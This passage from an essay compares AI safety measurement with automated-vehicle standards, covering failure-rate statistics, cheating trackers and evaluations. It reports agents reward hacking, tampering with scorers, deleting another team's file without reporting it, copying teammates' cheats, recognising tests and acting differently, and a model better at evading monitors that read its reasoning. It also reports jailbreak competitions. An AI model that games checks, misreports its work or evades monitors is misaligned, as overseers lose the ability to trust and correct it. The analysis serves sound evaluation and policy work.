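### Incidents without a denominator

The obvious unit of exposure for AI is a "use", but uses differ far more than miles do. A question about a recipe and a day's work by a coding agent could each count as one use. Suppose a model wrongly deletes people's files 10 times in a month, while answering 10 million requests and spending 20,000 hours on agent tasks. Its failure rate is one per million requests or one per 2,000 hours of agent work. Both figures are correct, but a developer would probably prefer to publish the first because it makes the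 model look safer.

People outside AI companies usually have only users' complaints to go on. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. The site also gives no count of uses, so if the total doubled next year, readers couldn't tell whether agents were misbehaving more often per use or people were using them more.

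Car regulators have had the same difficulty. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that by May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking hard for no obvious reason. The complaints were enough to justify questioning Tesla, but they didn't show how often the cars braked this way.

For catastrophes there isn't even a list of complaints. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would force someone to write down their assumptions and estimate the cost of each risk. But the estimate would still be a judgement about hypothetical events, so if a standard set a maximum expected loss, a developer could meet it by assuming milder events.

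Capability scores measure what a model can do, not how often it causes harm. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with stronger safeguards.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If 10,000 independent test runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures on average.

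| Test runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at one billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. AI developers also have one advantage over carmakers, because they can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once. If a short test cost one cent, three billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. Tests of agents that work for hours would cost far more.

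The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the tests are a random sample of real use. Miles driven on public roads fit that assumption fairly well, at least for the roads and weather in which the cars drove, but a laboratory test of an AI model may not fit it at all.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. Unless the test was tiny, luck can't explain such a large difference. But even 500 runs without a failure, for example, would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent, and that limit would apply only to situations like the ones OpenAI constructed. OpenAI added a similar caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)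 six days after publication, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

How often an AI agent cheats can depend heavily on its setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

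A developer that tested agents one at a time could therefore collect thousands of runs without a failure and still have a serious problem once customers put the agents into teams. The failures would also cluster, which violates the rule of three's assumption of independence.

Developers can make tests more realistic. In the same system card, OpenAI tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. This resembles replaying recorded sensor data through a car's new software, which the 2019 industry paper recommended. The simulation should represent OpenAI's own programmers well, but it is a poor sample of how everyone else uses the model.

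### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. A year later, Apollo Research, which evaluates models, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI then reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

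How much this weakens a test depends on which runs the model recognises. Suppose it recognises 41 per cent of 10,000 runs at random and behaves perfectly in those. That leaves about 5,900 informative runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a test that offers a model an easy chance to cheat or escape may look more artificial than a request to tidy a spreadsheet. If the model recognises exactly the runs that contain a temptation, the 10,000 clean runs provide almost no evidence of how it behaves when a temptation is real.

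The published percentages also cover only visible signs of test awareness. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations without always showing it, and expects tests to become more misleading over time. On that view, a new model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores has probably got worse. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, though an assessor can't assume that it does.

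In a famous case of this kind from the car industry, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers caught the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but this requires access to customers' data, which developers have good reasons to restrict.

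### The Gray Swan tracker

Testers can nevertheless measure some behaviour well enough to find large differences between models. One example is cheating, which matters because an agent that cheats may do damage and may also appear to have solved a problem that it bypassed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

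On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

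The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Among 20 models, it ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That difference is useful to a customer choosing between those two, but the tracker is much less good at separating models with similar scores. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, but the top of its confidence interval (1.2 to 7.8 per cent) almost reaches the 8.0 per cent scored by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

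AISI's figures have the same limitation. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. The margin of error for each rate is about three percentage points, so the order of the three models could easily be chance. AISI also used different tasks, in which models had to find hidden text in cybersecurity exercises, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

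### From a tracker to a standard

The tracker would first need a limit to serve as an outcome standard. Gray Swan publishes scores but no pass mark, and it isn't obvious whether 0.8 per cent is good. Researchers could give the same tasks to human employees and see how often they cut corners. This would provide a benchmark similar to the human one for cars, though some of the scenarios may make little sense for people.

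The standard would also need far more scenarios, because repeating one shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how the model would behave in a new one. To show that the rate was below 1 per cent, a developer would need a test with no failures across about 300 independent scenarios, 12 times as many as Gray Swan uses. The standard would have to weight the scenarios too, because a simple average counts deleting a colleague's work the same as taking a harmless shortcut.

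Somebody also has to decide what counts as cheating in each run. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and plants ways to cheat in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This makes the measurement repeatable, which NHTSA needs for a federal vehicle standard, but the planted cheats may not resemble those agents would find on their own. NIST had people confirm the cheating its own tool found, but still warned that the tool could miss cases and that its figures were not absolute claims about any model.

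Keeping test items secret makes a test harder for others to repeat. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. A standard could let several accredited laboratories share a confidential pool of items and replace them regularly. It would also have to specify whether laboratories test the model alone or the product with its safeguards.

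Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. UL 4600 has a similar weakness because it lets the assessor work for the company being assessed.

Even with all this, the standard would cover only cheating. Google's newest models trailed OpenAI's on that test but were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material an agent reads.

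### Differences that could break the forecast

A car is used for driving, whereas people use the same AI model to write software, discuss their health and run a business. A committee setting numerical limits for a model would have to choose one for each kind of harm, and it could never be sure that it had listed every kind. AI committees therefore have a stronger reason to write process standards than the car committees had, although they could still set numerical limits for a few narrow behaviours.

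Misuse also weakens the comparison with cars. Robotaxi passengers rarely try to make the car crash, but some people work hard to make a model help with a weapon, and average failure rates are a poor guide to what they can achieve. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages intended to break models' safeguards, and about 2.8 per cent worked. If every message had the same independent chance of working, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 succeeded an average of 133 times each. Some participants probably gave up early, but skill must explain much of the remaining difference. A safety standard for misuse therefore has to specify how capable the testers are, not just how many attempts they make.

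Model updates shorten the time any test result stays valid. The tracker lists five models that Google and OpenAI released between 10 and 18 November. OpenAI had already published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Waymo updates its software too, but it can pool data from hundreds of millions of miles because the task stays the same. For AI, a committee could require a quick set of tests for every release, but it would be easier to certify the developer's procedures instead of individual models.

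A new model also reaches its users almost at once. NHTSA can restrict an unusual vehicle to low speeds in one district, then expand the area later. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. At one billion uses a day, a fault that happens once in a million uses would occur about 1,000 times on the first day. This is a reason for governments to examine models before release, as European authorities do with automated vehicles, rather than rely on recalls.

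Frontier AI also has few developers, which makes binding rules more likely and easier to enforce. An authority could inspect all of them, and they could agree on a text faster than the car industry did. But the small number also makes regulatory capture easier and leaves outsiders dependent on the developers for access to unreleased models. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

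Some developers have asked for regulation, whereas carmakers mostly asked NHTSA for guidance that left them free to choose their methods. None of the eleven companies of 2019 proposed anything like Amodei's plan to let the government block risky training. Developers' requests for regulation should bring binding rules sooner, if legislators believe they are sincere. But a developer that supports regulation in general may still reject a particular limit, and a company that helps write the law can keep the limit vague.

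Frontier AI has no equivalent of the century of vehicle law that preceded automated driving, and this could help or hinder AI standards. Automated cars inherited driving licences, insurance, crash reports and safety regulators, and Waymo's human benchmark exists only because of them. AI legislators have to create the equivalents, but they don't inherit the American rule that a vehicle standard must be objective.

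### For and against the analogy

Cummings made the case for learning from cars in 2023. She argued that the AI in cars and in chatbots works on the same principles, since both make statistical guesses from their training data, and drew five lessons:

- automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer;
- AI fails in ways that are hard to predict;
- a probabilistic guess is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty;
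- developers must keep maintaining a model as the world changes;
- failures affect whole systems, as when 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their control centre and caused a traffic jam.

Later evidence has only partly supported her technical pessimism. She wrote that language models could not cope with missing information, but they have since helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, and Waymo's injury-crash rate is far below that of human drivers. The lessons about prediction and maintenance are better supported. Waymo's failed school-bus fix is a maintenance problem, and the agents in Vaid's experiments behaved in a way that tests of single agents would have missed.

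Cummings opposed both a ban and a pause. She wanted agencies to set operating boundaries and issue permits without deferring to industry, and to hire people who understood the technology. This advice doesn't depend on cars and chatbots working the same way, because an agency needs people who can understand a safety case to judge one for either a robotaxi or a language model.

Proponents of safety cases for frontier AI also borrow from older industries. Their best argument is that a safety case can combine tests, safeguards and monitoring when no single measurement is enough. Feakins and colleagues object only to copying the form of a safety case without the engineering behind it. GovAI's objection to numerical risk limits is more basic, because it would rule out borrowing any such limit from transport.

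Evidence about an AI agent's failure may also be less reliable than evidence about a car crash. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second from the car's data. For an AI agent, the closest record is its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this reasoning. Monitors can still watch an agent's actions, and Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. But actions alone may not show whether an agent made a mistake or meant to do what it did.

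### One industry is weak evidence

Aviation would have suggested a different forecast. Unlike the car documents, it has an outcome limit, which Ziosi and colleagues cite as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers show that an aircraft meets this limit by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, not by flying three billion hours without a crash. For example, if either of two independent systems can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

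That method doesn't transfer to frontier models either. Nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and a second copy of the same model is not an independent backup. But aviation shows that a safety-critical industry can set a numerical safety target, so the car committees' failure to set one was not inevitable.

The same companies and some of the same people worked on several of the eight car documents whose dates this history relies on, so the documents are not eight independent observations. If we start with no idea how common a pattern is, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next case will match after n matching cases at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight independent cases would give 90 per cent, but counting the car industry as one case gives 67 per cent, before allowing for any differences between cars and AI.
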